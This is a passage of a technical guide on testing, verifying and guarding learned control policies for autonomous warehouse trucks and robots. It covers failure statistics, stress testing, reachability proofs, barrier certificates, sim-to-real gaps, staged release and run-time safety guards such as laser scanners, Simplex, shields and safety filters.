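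3. Calculate the indifference point for each kind of harm and compare it with the tolerable rate in the risk assessment. Repeat the calculation with discounting for harm that comes late.
4. Separate the terms that measure outcomes from those that hint at how to drive. Ask for a proof or a convincing argument that the hints leave the best policy unchanged.
5. Look for outcomes that the reward omits or counts twice.
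6. If the developers used constrained training, ask what one unit of cost means, and inspect the costs of individual runs as well as their average.
7. If they used a logical specification, compare the final formula with the original and list every starting point that the refinement excluded.
8. Match every hazard in the hazard analysis to a reward term, a piece of protective equipment or both.
9. Find a test for each incentive on the list, and check the real task measures over the whole of training for a point at which they fell while the reward kept rising.
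10. Read the history of changes to the reward and confirm that the developers repeated the affected tests after each one.
11. Reject any safety claim whose only evidence is the score.

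## Testing and verifying the trained policy

Engineers have to run the frozen policy or analyse it mathematically to find out what it does. Running it many times and counting failures gives a failure rate for conditions like those of the test. Searching for situations in which it fails finds problems much sooner but usually gives no failure rate. A mathematical proof covers every case, but only for a model of the truck.

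### Counting failures

If a policy fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A test without failures rules out, with 95% confidence, every value of p for which this chance is below 5%. At the boundary, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

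p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical *rule of three*, a manufacturer can claim a failure rate below one in 100 after 300 deliveries without a failure. The rule also applies to operating time, so t hours without a failure limit the rate to about 3/t per hour.

To show a rate of fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the manufacturer needs about 3 million failure-free hours. A fleet of 100 trucks that each run 6,000 hours a year takes five years to accumulate them. If one failure occurs, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million hours, or nearly eight years.

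One failure per million hours is also the upper limit for performance level d. That limit applies to hardware, so the comparison only indicates the scale of the problem, and ISO 13849-1 does not require 3 million hours of driving with a policy. Still, a pilot project can prove little about such low failure rates. One truck running day and night for six weeks collects about 1,000 hours, which, without a failure, rules out only rates above one failure in 330 hours.

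Simulated runs are much cheaper. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving road truck in simulations where another vehicle cut in front of the truck. The planner is conventional software, but the same statistics apply to a learned policy. The truck never collided in 2,000 random runs, which took 26 hours, so its collision rate could still be as high as one in 670. At that speed, 3 million runs would take four and a half years on one rented computer or less than two days on 1,000 of them. Both options would cost about $47,000 at the quoted price of $1.20 an hour per computer.

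Computing time is therefore not the main obstacle. The rule of three is valid only if the trials have the same mix of conditions as real service, and 3 million hours in empty aisles would not show how the policy performs in crowded ones. The trials must also be independent. If a frozen, deterministic policy faces the same scene 1,000 times in a deterministic simulator, the 1,000 runs count as one trial.

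### Searching for failures

Warner and colleagues then used two methods to search for errors in the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position that would cause collisions. *Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to train an opponent to choose such errors, with more reward for errors that are more likely to occur. *Diffusion-based failure sampling* uses a generator to produce random sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, and retrains the generator on those. After 1,000 training runs each, the opponent caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs and the generator in about 3%.

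The programs chose the errors to cause collisions, so neither figure is a collision rate for the truck. The opponent was efficient but tended to repeat one pattern, and its errors were much less probable than the generator's. The generator found nine collisions. In four, the truck could not physically have braked hard enough, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. They also sorted 300 of the failures the opponent found into three groups, which a developer could turn into permanent test cases.

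*Importance sampling* can turn a directed search into a failure rate. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), aviation engineers generate more simulated encounters of the dangerous kind, then reweight the results to remove the bias. Each failure counts as

p(x) / q(x)

where p(x) is the probability of situation x in service and q(x) is its probability in the test.

For example, a person might step out at a blind corner on one pass in 10,000, and the tester might make this happen on half of the simulated passes. Each resulting collision then counts as 0.0002 of a collision. If 1,000 simulated passes produce 20 collisions, the estimated rate is four collisions per million passes. Random testing would need about five million passes to produce 20 collisions.

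The estimate depends on the figure of one in 10,000. If people step out ten times as often, the collision rate is ten times as high. The test also reveals little about dangers the tester did not think of. Even if the tester saw no failures on the 500 passes without a pedestrian, the policy could still fail on one such pass in 170 for some other reason. A more careful estimator, such as the one in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), adds a confidence level for a finite number of samples, but it cannot correct a wrong assumption about the warehouse.

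*Subset simulation* splits a rare event into steps that are easier to observe. If a truck comes within two metres of a person on one trip in 100, within half a metre on one in 100 of those trips, and touches the person on one in 100 of the half-metre trips, the probability of contact is one in a million per trip. Engineers can estimate the probability of each step from a few thousand runs. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing for self-driving vehicles, used similar techniques but named the large number of variables in a scenario as a key limitation. A scenario with ten people, each with a position, a speed and a time at which they turn, already has dozens of variables.

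*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) argues that searching for runs with a low reward works badly for well-trained policies, because their reward stays high in ordinary conditions. Its method uses knowledge of how the task can go wrong, and reduced testing effort by more than half compared with random tests. Testers can also start from failures recorded during training, but *DreamTest* (2026) warns that the finished policy may no longer fail in those situations, and that a search starting from them may simply find them again. An assessor should ask developers to rerun every reported failure on the shipped policy and to count only new failures as discoveries.

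#### Generated scenarios for an industrial robot

In *Vision Language Model-Based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1, a language model that also accepts images, to plan the movements of two people in a simulated warehouse. They tested a robot from the Spanish manufacturer PAL Robotics that ran conventional navigation software. The language model was given a labelled map, the robot's route and a requirement, and had to create a scenario in which the robot would violate that requirement. It described a plausible scene, chose paths for the people, and revised the paths up to four times using the simulation results. For comparison, they ran the same system without this feedback.

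The table shows the results for the requirement to keep a safe distance. The collision figures are the average number of times the robot ran into a person.

| Route | Average distance to nearest object, no feedback | Average distance, with feedback | Collisions, no feedback | Collisions, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.02 m | 0.67 m | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 3.72 m | 0.81 m | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.95 m | 0.39 m | 0.7 | 8.0 |
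| 4 | 3.43 m | 1.43 m | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.23 m | 1.50 m | 3.5 | 5.3 |

Feedback made the scenarios much harder on most routes. But the collision count is a better measure than the distance, which is averaged over the whole trip. That average can be large even if the robot once passes dangerously close to someone, and small just because a simulated person follows the robot around.

When Wu and colleagues repeated their most effective distance scenarios 30 times each, the number of collisions varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.6, so a robot that passes a generated scenario once may fail it the next time. The feedback also made people's and robots' movements less varied on all five routes, so a tester looking for different kinds of failure should run the versions with and without it.

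Searching for failures cannot show that there are none. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* says this of both stress testing and estimates of failure probability, because neither necessarily covers every possible scenario.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis calculates limits on the states a machine can reach from a given set of starting states. At each step, a program calculates the range of commands the network can issue in the current set of states, then the set of states those commands can lead to. If none of these sets contains a dangerous state, the machine is safe whichever of the starting states it begins in, including those nobody tested.

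A toy policy with a single unit shows why this is difficult. A truck approaches a person who is standing still and must stay at least 2 metres away. Once a second, it sets its speed in metres per second to

max(0, 0.4d − 0.8)

where d is the distance to the person in metres. The truck starts between 4 and 5 metres away, so its first speed is between 0.8 and 1.2 m/s. A simple program subtracts the highest speed from the shortest distance and the lowest speed from the longest distance. It concludes that the truck will be between 2.8 and 4.2 metres away after one second and between 1.92 and 3.88 metres away after two. It therefore can't rule out a violation.

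In fact the truck is safe. Each second, its distance changes from d to 0.6d + 0.8 metres, so it is between 2.72 and 3.08 metres away after two seconds. The program calculated too wide a range because it combined the position of a truck 4 metres away with the speed of a truck 5 metres away. Splitting the starting range in half solves the problem here, since the shortest calculated distance after two seconds is then 2.32 metres for the near half and 2.5 metres for the far half. More advanced programs also keep track of how the speed depends on the starting distance.

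In a larger network, if the current set of states allows k units of this kind to be either active or stuck at zero, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations to check. Seven such units give 128 combinations, while 500 would give more than 10¹⁵⁰.

Results from the ARCH-COMP competition's problems show what sizes of system can be verified. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) recommends the competition's reports as a survey of this field. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compared their program CLIPPER with five others on 12 of the problems. The machines had 2 to 12 state variables, the networks had roughly 50 to 500 units in their hidden layers, and the analysis covered 10 to 50 steps. Four of the 12 requirements do not hold, and CLIPPER certified six of the other eight, more than any other program. No program certified a quadcopter with 12 state variables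 or a docking spacecraft with only four.

In one of the problems, which resembles a truck's task, a robot starts somewhere in a square 0.2 units wide and must reach a goal within six seconds without touching an obstacle. CLIPPER took 865 seconds to certify an ordinary policy and 106 seconds to certify one trained to resist disturbances. If a unit is one metre, a warehouse of 50 by 30 metres contains 37,500 such squares. At 106 seconds each, certifying them all would take 46 days, and that would cover only one starting direction, starting speed, goal and obstacle.

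The proof also covers only the moments when the model updates the robot's position, every 0.2 seconds. A robot that cuts the corner of an obstacle between two updates could still pass verification. An engineer can allow for this by enlarging the obstacle by the distance the robot can travel between updates.

### Barrier certificates

A *barrier certificate* can prove safety for an unlimited time without calculating where the machine will be at each step. It is a function B of the state x, and Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, give three conditions for it:

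- B(x) ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
- B(next state) ≤ λ × B(x) in every state that is not unsafe, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

If a machine starts with B at or below zero, B can never become positive, so the machine never becomes unsafe. The control barrier function h uses the opposite sign convention. A filter uses h to correct commands, whereas B is used to prove that the policy needs no correction.

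For the toy truck, B = 2 − d is a barrier certificate. B is at most −2 in the starting range and positive when d is less than 2 metres. Since the next distance is 0.6d + 0.8, the next value of B is 0.6 × (2 − d), which satisfies the third condition with λ = 0.6. This short calculation proves that the truck stays safe forever, while the simple reachability program could not prove it safe for two seconds.

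For a real policy, nobody can write B down by hand, so engineers usually train a second neural network to serve as B and then check the conditions. They can do this at the points of a grid, with a safety margin large enough to cover the gaps between points. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a machine with two state variables needs 10,000 points, while one with six needs a trillion.

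A new rack in the warehouse can also invalidate a certificate. Lv and colleagues developed a way to repair the certificate locally. Their program draws a box around the new obstacle and keeps the old policy and certificate everywhere else. Inside the box, it first tries to adjust only the last layer of the certificate network. If that fails, it also adjusts the policy, and as a last resort it retrains both. It then checks that the old and new certificates are compatible wherever the machine can cross the edge of the box.

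Five obstacles were added, one after another, to each of four small control problems. The program repaired all 20 cases, 15 of them by changing only the certificate's last layer. The repairs took between 11 seconds and 15½ minutes. Retraining everything from scratch succeeded within two hours in only three cases, always for the first obstacle. The headline speedup of 17.3 times is the average for those three cases, which range from about 3.5 to 26 times. After five obstacles, the policies' average reward was 16.2% lower than before.

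The 20 repairs are strong evidence that the method works on small problems whose equations are known, but Lv and colleagues do not deal with perception errors or with differences between the model and the machine. On the toy truck, a scanner that reads 0.3 metres too far would make the truck settle 1.7 metres from the person rather than 2, even though the proof is correct. If engineers can guarantee that the error never exceeds 0.3 metres, they can prove a distance of 2.3 metres so that the real truck stays at least 2 metres away.

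### Why cameras are so difficult

When a policy takes camera images as input, no equation gives the image that the camera will record from a given position. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) identifies the lack of such an equation as the central problem, because a program needs one to follow a set of positions through the control loop. Even a 32-by-32-pixel colour image contains 3,072 numbers. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) points out that safety requirements are also harder to state for images. For example, "stay two metres from people" describes positions, not pixels.

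Many proofs about image networks show that the output stays acceptable if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, object that such limits do not match the structure of many real visual effects, and they model geometric changes instead. For example, a slight camera tilt moves the edge of a rack in the image and changes some pixels from black to white.

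A common solution is to replace the camera in the proof with another neural network that generates an image for each position. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, applied this to a car that must brake to avoid hitting a stationary obstacle, using a policy trained with reinforcement learning. They divided all combinations of distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells, and tried to prove for each cell that the car stops in time.

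| Stand-in for the camera | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing greyscale image generator | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 GPU-hours |
| New colour image generator | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 GPU-hours |

Most of the crashes are unavoidable. With full braking, the simulated car slows at 7.9 m/s², so no policy could stop it in time in about 32% of the area covered by the cells. Nearly all the undecided cells are ones the program had not yet analysed.

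The greyscale proof is complete, but it covers a car that sees less realistic images. On a scale where 1 means identical structure, the greyscale generator's images scored 0.449 against real frames from the driving simulator, while the new colour generator's scored 0.823. Akinwande and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to the system in which a generator replaces the camera, and that no formal guarantee connects that system to the camera.

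In the same study, the more accurate network was harder to verify. A large network that estimated distance from the image had an average error of 0.17 metres, but the verification program verified only 10 cells in about 10 GPU-hours. A smaller network of a simpler type had more than twice the error, but the program verified 120 cells in the same time. A manufacturer that chose the more easily verified network might therefore end up with a truck that estimates distance less accurately.

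### From the simulator to the real floor

Every simulated test has the same weakness as these proofs. The real truck can fail either where the simulated truck also fails, or where the simulated truck succeeds and the two behave differently. Its failure rate therefore satisfies

p(real) ≤ p(simulated) + p(mismatch)

where p(mismatch) is the probability that the simulated truck succeeds in a situation where the real one fails. More simulation reduces uncertainty about the first term only.

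For the second term, engineers have to run the same situations in the simulator and on the real truck. If they compare 300 random situations and find no mismatch, the rule of three limits p(mismatch) to 1%. With three million successful simulated runs, the total limit is then 1% plus one in a million, so almost all of it comes from the physical tests. Lowering the mismatch limit to one in a million would take three million physical runs without a mismatch. Because of the sim-to-real gap, engineers therefore still need the test hours that simulation was supposed to save. Measurements on a particular truck can narrow the gap for that truck, but demonstrating such a low limit this way would still take the same number of physical runs.

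Published studies often don't examine the gap. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that these reflect real outcomes. It is useful to compare quantities such as stopping distance, reaction delay and clearance, because they reveal small differences long before a collision does.

Warner and colleagues suggest making the simulator deliberately pessimistic. They treat their simulated sensor errors as the largest that the specification allows, so a real sensor that meets the specification should be at least as safe. This is a good principle because it replaces a vague question about realism with a requirement that engineers can measure. But their model draws a new error at each step, and these errors average zero. A badly aligned scanner makes the same error every time, which can be more dangerous than larger errors that cancel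 out, so the specification has to limit steady errors as well.

Failures in simulation are more useful than successes for testing the real system. If a simulated truck hits a pallet, engineers can recreate the scene with a dummy load and check within minutes whether the real truck hits it too. Akinwande and colleagues cite research in which failures found in a learned model of a robot's surroundings also occurred in the real world.

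#### Conditions absent from training

If a policy was trained without examples of low sunlight through a loading door, it will still issue a command in those conditions, and an ordinary network's output does not show that the command may be unreliable. Testing in the simulator used for training will not expose the problem if that simulator does not include low sunlight. If the glare affects one trip in 1,000 and always causes a failure, the real failure rate is at least one in 1,000, even if millions of simulated trips succeeded.

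The safety case should list the conditions in which the truck may operate, and the testers should report results for each separately. Each condition needs its own trials, so to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 for each of 20 conditions, the manufacturer needs 3,000 runs without a failure per condition, or 60,000 in all. Combinations such as a wet floor and a heavy load require more runs. Conditions that nobody listed remain untested, and only a guard that works independently of the policy can protect people in them.

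### What evidence survives retraining

Retraining the policy invalidates the old test results, even if the aim was only to improve the truck's behaviour at one corner, but much of the test preparation remains useful.

| Evidence | What survives | What engineers must do again |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | The hazards, if the task and site are unchanged | Check for new behaviour that could cause them |
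| Failure-free hours | Nothing, as a limit on the new policy's failure rate | Start again from zero |
| Known failure cases | The test scenarios | Rerun all of them, then search for new failures |
| Reachability proof | The model and the requirement | Repeat the calculation |
| Barrier certificate | The conditions on starting and unsafe states | Check the condition on the next state |
| Simulator comparison | Results for speeds and manoeuvres that the new policy still uses | Compare any new ones |
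| Tests of the scanner and brakes | The results, if equipment, settings and loads are unchanged | Measure how often the policy triggers a stop |

A barrier certificate for an old policy may also prove that a new policy is safe. Only the certificate's condition on the next state involves the policy, so only that condition has to be checked again. If the check fails, the new policy may still be safe, but proving it requires a different certificate.

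Retraining restarts the count of failure-free hours, so frequent updates limit how low a failure rate the manufacturer can demonstrate. If it retrains the policy every three months, 100 trucks collect 150,000 hours with each version. Even with no failures, that is only enough to show that the rate is below one failure in 50,000 hours. To show a rate below one in a million hours, the manufacturer would have to leave the policy unchanged for five years, even if it knew how to fix some of its faults.

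Hours driven under the old policy should not count towards the new policy's failure rate, even if the update is small. The manufacturer could argue that some of the old evidence still applies, and support this by feeding recorded sensor data to both policies and comparing their commands. Identical commands are reassuring, but one different command can take the truck to a place the old policy never visited, where there is no recorded data. The comparison is best used to choose tests.

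### Staged release

Since no test before delivery can settle whether a new policy is safe, manufacturers have good reason to release it in stages. They might start with one truck in an aisle closed to pedestrians, then allow trained staff, higher speeds and more trucks as the results come in. These hours have no sim-to-real gap, because the truck operates on the real floor, with its real scanner and around real people. If the policy has a serious fault, fewer people are exposed to it, and the manufacturer can return to the previous version.

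Monitoring speeds this up by counting events that are much more common than accidents. If trucks make ten protective stops an hour, 100 hours yield about 1,000 stops, enough to estimate the rate to within about 6% if the stops are independent. The manufacturer would notice within a day if the rate doubled. Near misses may be informative too. In 19 of the 300 runs of Warner and colleagues' failure generator, the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds, and nine of those 19 ended in a collision. That ratio doesn't apply to a warehouse, because the runs were designed to go wrong, but it does show that time to collision can identify dangerous runs.

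The weakness of staged release is that each stage relies on evidence from a smaller one. After 1,000 hours without a dangerous failure, the true rate could still be three per 1,000 hours. If the next stage lasts 10,000 hours, the manufacturer has to accept that the earlier evidence does not rule out up to 30 failures. This is defensible if the scanner stops the truck when the policy fails, but not if the policy is the only protection, because the manufacturer would then be testing it on the people in the aisles.

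Counts of common events, such as protective stops, can also be misleading. A load that sticks out above the scanner's beam can hit somebody without triggering a stop, so the number of stops could fall while this danger remained. Conditions in the warehouse also change, and results from a quiet February may not apply to the weeks before Christmas. Before each stage, the manufacturer should write down which results will stop the release and who has the authority to stop it, because people can easily explain away the first bad week after months of smooth operation.

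## Guarding the policy while it runs

The usual answer to the certification problem is to leave the policy uncertified and certify a simple run-time guard that can overrule it. This works only if the guard detects danger in time, can control the motors or brakes independently of the policy, and has a safe state to bring the machine to.

### The protective field

The simplest guard on a truck is a safety laser scanner with a protective field. Builders can buy these scanners already rated. The SICK S300, for example, may be used in controls at performance level d, according to the copy of its manual on ManualsHive.

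The field has to be longer than the truck's stopping distance, which is

v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time of the scanner and controls, and a the deceleration. The table assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a loaded truck that brakes at 0.75 m/s². These figures are illustrative, and a builder has to use values for the actual truck.

| Speed | Travel before braking starts | Braking distance | Stopping distance | Field length with basic supplements |
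|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.67 m | 0.97 m | 1.18 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.45 m | 1.50 m | 1.95 m | 2.17 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.60 m | 2.67 m | 3.27 m | 3.48 m |

Driving a third faster, at 2 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s, lengthens the stopping distance by two thirds.

The supplements in the last column come from SICK's *Operating instructions microScan3 Safety laser scanner* (2016). SICK adds 65 mm as a basic margin and 150 mm for a truck with little ground clearance, because the scanner detects a leg above the foot and the truck could still hit the toes. It adds another 350 mm if there is reflective material near the field, and a further allowance for brakes that weaken with age. DGUV studied the errors people make when sizing these fields on transport vehicles, and warns that scanners detect very imprecisely at the edges.

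The same supplements apply on both sides of the truck. A truck one metre wide needs a field 1.43 metres wide, or 2.13 metres near reflective material. In a two-metre aisle, the racks would be inside the wider field and the truck would not move. SICK also requires separate calculations for turns, since a straight field does not cover the floor that a turning truck sweeps. If the truck switches fields according to its steering angle, the safety system needs a reliable measurement of that angle.

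SICK's calculation assumes that a person who notices the truck stands still. The truck in the table takes 2.3 seconds to stop from 1.5 m/s. Somebody walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, the approach speed SICK uses for stationary machines, covers almost 3.7 metres in that time. The truck would need a field of about 5.6 metres plus supplements to stop before they meet, and a field that long would also detect many people who were in no danger.

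### The Simplex arrangement

The scanner can only stop the truck. The *Simplex* arrangement, from the 1990s, allows other responses. An untrusted controller runs the machine while a simple trusted controller stands by, and a monitor switches to the trusted one before the machine reaches a state from which it cannot recover.

In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) built this for a small four-wheeled rover whose policy they had trained by reinforcement learning to drive along corridors. The policy received three distances from a laser sensor and chose the speed and rate of turn. The monitor used the same distances to define three zones. The trusted controller limited the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle zone. In the inner zone, it stopped the rover until a person confirmed that the rover could continue.

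The policy and the monitor ran on the same circuit board, separated by a *hypervisor*, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. The policy's side had the camera and an internet connection, but only the monitor's side, which was trusted, could send commands to the motors.

The policy's own commands never exceeded 1 m/s, so the speed limits never took effect in ordinary runs. To test the guard, Nesti and colleagues threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and the guard triggered a stop within one 0.1-second sensor cycle. They also doubled the policy's speed commands to imitate a cyberattack. The rover swerved more, but the zones limited its speed and it finished the course without a stop. These demonstrations on a 20-metre course do not provide a failure rate. Nesti and colleagues set the zone limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor, so a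 more slippery floor would need new limits.

The safety argument also depends on the isolation. If the hypervisor failed, a fault on the policy's side could disable the monitor, so an assessor has to examine the hypervisor as well. Both virtual machines on the rover ran versions of Linux, which is acceptable for research but means that the trusted side contains much more code than the short rule about zones.

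To switch at the right time, the monitor needs a model of what the trusted controller can recover from. For a truck that can brake to a standstill, this is the stopping distance. Nesti and colleagues also tested a pendulum that has to balance upright. They calculated a set of angles and speeds from which the trusted controller was certain to restore balance. The guarantee holds if the monitor switches while the machine is still inside that set, so the builder has to allow for movement between checks.

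### Shields

A *shield* checks each action before the machine carries it out and blocks any action that it cannot prove safe. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, explain the idea with a train that must not pass a point e. The train is at position x with speed v. At least once every T seconds, its controller chooses between braking at rate B and accelerating at rate A. The shield permits acceleration only if

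x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

The first three terms give the train's position after it has accelerated for T seconds, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. A truck at 1.5 m/s that checks every 0.1 seconds, accelerates at 0.5 m/s² and brakes at 0.75 m/s² may speed up only if it has at least 1.75 metres of free floor ahead. The shield never allows an action that would leave too little room to brake, so the proof holds for any length of time. The proof assumes that the real machine never accelerates harder or brakes more weakly than the model.

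#### Shields that learn about the machine

A builder who does not know exactly how well a truck brakes has to assume the worst, and the truck then drives too cautiously. Feng and colleagues developed shields that become less strict as they learn about the machine. In one of their train examples, the real acceleration is

θu + φ

where u is the commanded acceleration, θ describes how strongly the train responds, and φ is a constant disturbance, such as a push from a slope. The shield starts with cautious limits for both unknowns and tightens them as measurements come in.

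Suppose a truck commands braking at 1 m/s². If θ is known only to be at least 0.6 and φ at most 0.1, the minimum deceleration is 0.5 m/s², and the shield must allow 2.25 metres to stop from 1.5 m/s. If measurements narrow the bounds to at least 0.9 for θ and at most 0.05 for φ, the minimum deceleration rises to 0.85 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to 1.32 metres. The guarantee is probabilistic because the measurements contain noise.

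In this example the unknowns stay constant, so the shield keeps the tightest limits it has found. On a truck, limits learned on a dry floor would be wrong on a wet one. Feng and colleagues also describe a version in which the disturbance varies with position, but it needs a limit on how quickly the disturbance can change, and grip changes abruptly at the edge of a puddle. An assessor would have to treat the rule for updating the limits as part of the safety function, because it determines how late the truck may brake.

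#### Shields around people

A shield for a robot arm has to predict people's movements as well as the arm's. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) uses reachability analysis for both. At every check, the shield takes the policy's next short piece of movement and adds a complete braking movement. It then calculates all the space that the arm could occupy during this time and all the space that the person could reach. If the two never overlap, the arm carries out the short piece. Otherwise, the arm follows the last braking movement that passed the check.

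The arm starts at rest and always has a verified way of stopping, so it cannot hit anybody while moving, as long as nobody moves faster than the maximum speed set in the model. A person can still walk into the stationary arm, which counts as safe under this method.

The shield should check more often than the policy acts. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for training robots around people, gives 200 milliseconds as a typical duration for one policy action. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 32 cm in that time, and a shield that checked only once per action would have to keep that whole distance free. With a check every 10 milliseconds, the person can move only 1.6 cm between checks. A rule against any contact would prevent the robot from handing somebody an object, so Human-Robot Gym also has a mode that slows the arm to 5 mm/s before contact.

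### Barrier-function filters

A shield gives a yes or no to an action, which can make the machine jerk between full speed and braking. The control barrier function filter that Yang and colleagues used during training corrects the command gradually, and it can also run in service. Written for continuous time, its condition on the safety margin h is

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The nearer the machine is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach it. If h starts at or above zero and some available command always satisfies the inequality, h never becomes negative.

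For a truck driving straight at a stationary obstacle, with h again the distance d minus half a metre, the inequality limits the speed to

α × (d − 0.5)

With α = 0.5 per second, the truck may drive at 1.5 m/s when it is 3.5 metres away and at 0.5 m/s when 1.5 metres away. Slowing from 1.5 m/s in this way takes a deceleration of 0.75 m/s², exactly what the truck's brakes can provide.

With α = 2, the filter would permit 1.5 m/s until the truck was 1.25 metres from the obstacle. The truck needs 1.5 metres to stop, so it would hit the obstacle. The inequality is still correct, but no available command satisfies it. Engineers can correct this by subtracting the braking distance from h as well. The filter therefore needs the equations of motion, the motor and brake limits, and the positions and possible movements of the obstacles.

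#### Barriers learned from data

Working out h by hand becomes difficult when several people and robots move at once. Farrell, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario*, trained neural networks to serve as h. They recorded about ten minutes of driving for each type of robot and 30 minutes of two people walking. From these recordings, they trained one network to predict each robot's movements and separate networks to assess safety around stationary obstacles, pedestrians and other robots. While driving, each robot evaluated up to 35 combinations of speed and turn, rejected those that led to a negative h, and used the remaining one that was best for reaching its goal.

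Farrell and colleagues tested 27 combinations of obstacles, speeds and numbers of robots ten times each, without a collision. They then had the robots carry out simulated pick-up and delivery jobs while people walked through the test area. The distances in the table are the closest approaches.

| Robots and maximum speed | Pedestrians | Closest distance | Path length | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
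| Four at 1 m/s | 0 | 0.76 m | 17.9 m | 0.66 m/s |
| Four at 1 m/s | 2 | 0.71 m | 19.5 m | 0.63 m/s |
| Two at 1.5 m/s | 0 | 0.93 m | 15.7 m | 1.07 m/s |
| Two at 1.5 m/s | 2 | 0.74 m | 18.6 m | 1.03 m/s |

The robots mostly avoided people by taking longer routes, and lost little speed. With four robots and two pedestrians, the smallest clearance was only one centimetre above the required 0.7 metres. If the 270 collision-free runs were independent and typical of service, they would suggest a collision rate of at most about 1% per run.

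These networks work well for driving, but they would be hard to certify as the guard. Training penalised violations of the inequality at recorded positions, so it does not prove that the inequality holds everywhere. The builder would therefore have to verify the guard with the same difficult methods as the policy. A motion-capture system also supplied the exact positions of robots and people, whereas a warehouse truck must rely on its own scanner.

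### Predictive safety filters

A *predictive safety filter* does not need a formula for h. At each step, it searches for a backup plan that would bring the machine to a known safe state if the policy's command went ahead. Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, describe the procedure:

1. The policy proposes a command.
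2. The filter predicts the state that would follow.
3. It looks for a sequence of commands that leads from there to a safe state without breaking any limit on the way.
4. If it finds one, the machine carries out the policy's command.
5. If it finds none, it changes the command as little as necessary to make a backup plan possible.

If the model is exact, the filter always has a safe plan available, because the rest of the previous backup plan is still valid. For a truck, the safe state could be a standstill in free space. Braking from 1.5 m/s at 0.75 m/s² takes two seconds, so a filter with 0.1-second steps must plan at least 20 steps ahead. The policy can plan a route across the whole warehouse while the filter checks only the next few metres.

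A real truck never moves exactly as predicted. Wabersich and colleagues therefore add a range for the model's errors and a description of random disturbances. They then surround the planned path with a tube wide enough to contain the actual path with a chosen probability. They demonstrated the method on a simulated car.

The guarantee then applies to each moment separately. If the chosen probability is 99%, the truck may be outside its limits for an average of 36 seconds per hour of driving. A builder has to choose a far higher probability and show that the assumed distribution of disturbances is accurate even for the rarest values.

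| Guard | What the model has to describe | What it guarantees if the model is right | How it could fail on a truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective field | The longest stopping distance at each speed | The truck stops before reaching a detected person who stands still | Worn brakes exceed the allowance |
| Simplex | The states from which the fallback can recover | The fallback recovers the machine if the monitor switches in time | A heavier load shrinks the set of recoverable states |
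| Shield | Limits on acceleration, braking and other people's movements | Every permitted action leaves a safe way out | Somebody runs faster than the model allows |
| Barrier-function filter | Equations of motion and limits of the motors and brakes | h stays at or above zero | No available command satisfies the inequality |
| Predictive safety filter | The same, with ranges for errors and disturbances | The machine stays within its limits with a chosen probability | A wet floor causes larger errors than assumed |

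### Combining several guards

Engineers can put several of these guards around the same policy. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, developed such a design for the Japanese company Hitachi and describes it in *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production*. A simulated robot arm had to move a workpiece to a target while a person entered its workspace in various ways. The researchers trained the arm's movements by reinforcement learning, went through a list of general AI risks, and chose a countermeasure for each relevant one. Together, the countermeasures formed an envelope around the policy, based on an architecture in TR 5469.

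The researchers ran 10,000 scenarios and counted how many the arm completed safely and how many successfully. They needed both figures because an arm that never moves is safe but completes no tasks. Each safeguard improved safety, and using all of them together improved it most. However, the arm completed fewer tasks because the envelope sometimes intervened when the policy would have managed safely without it.

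Fraunhofer IKS considers the loss of productivity acceptable, but its account gives no rates, so a builder cannot tell how many dangerous scenarios remained or how many fewer tasks were completed because of the extra safety. In *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration*, Kreutz, Beck and colleagues (2026) also conclude from the simulations that the measures are effective.

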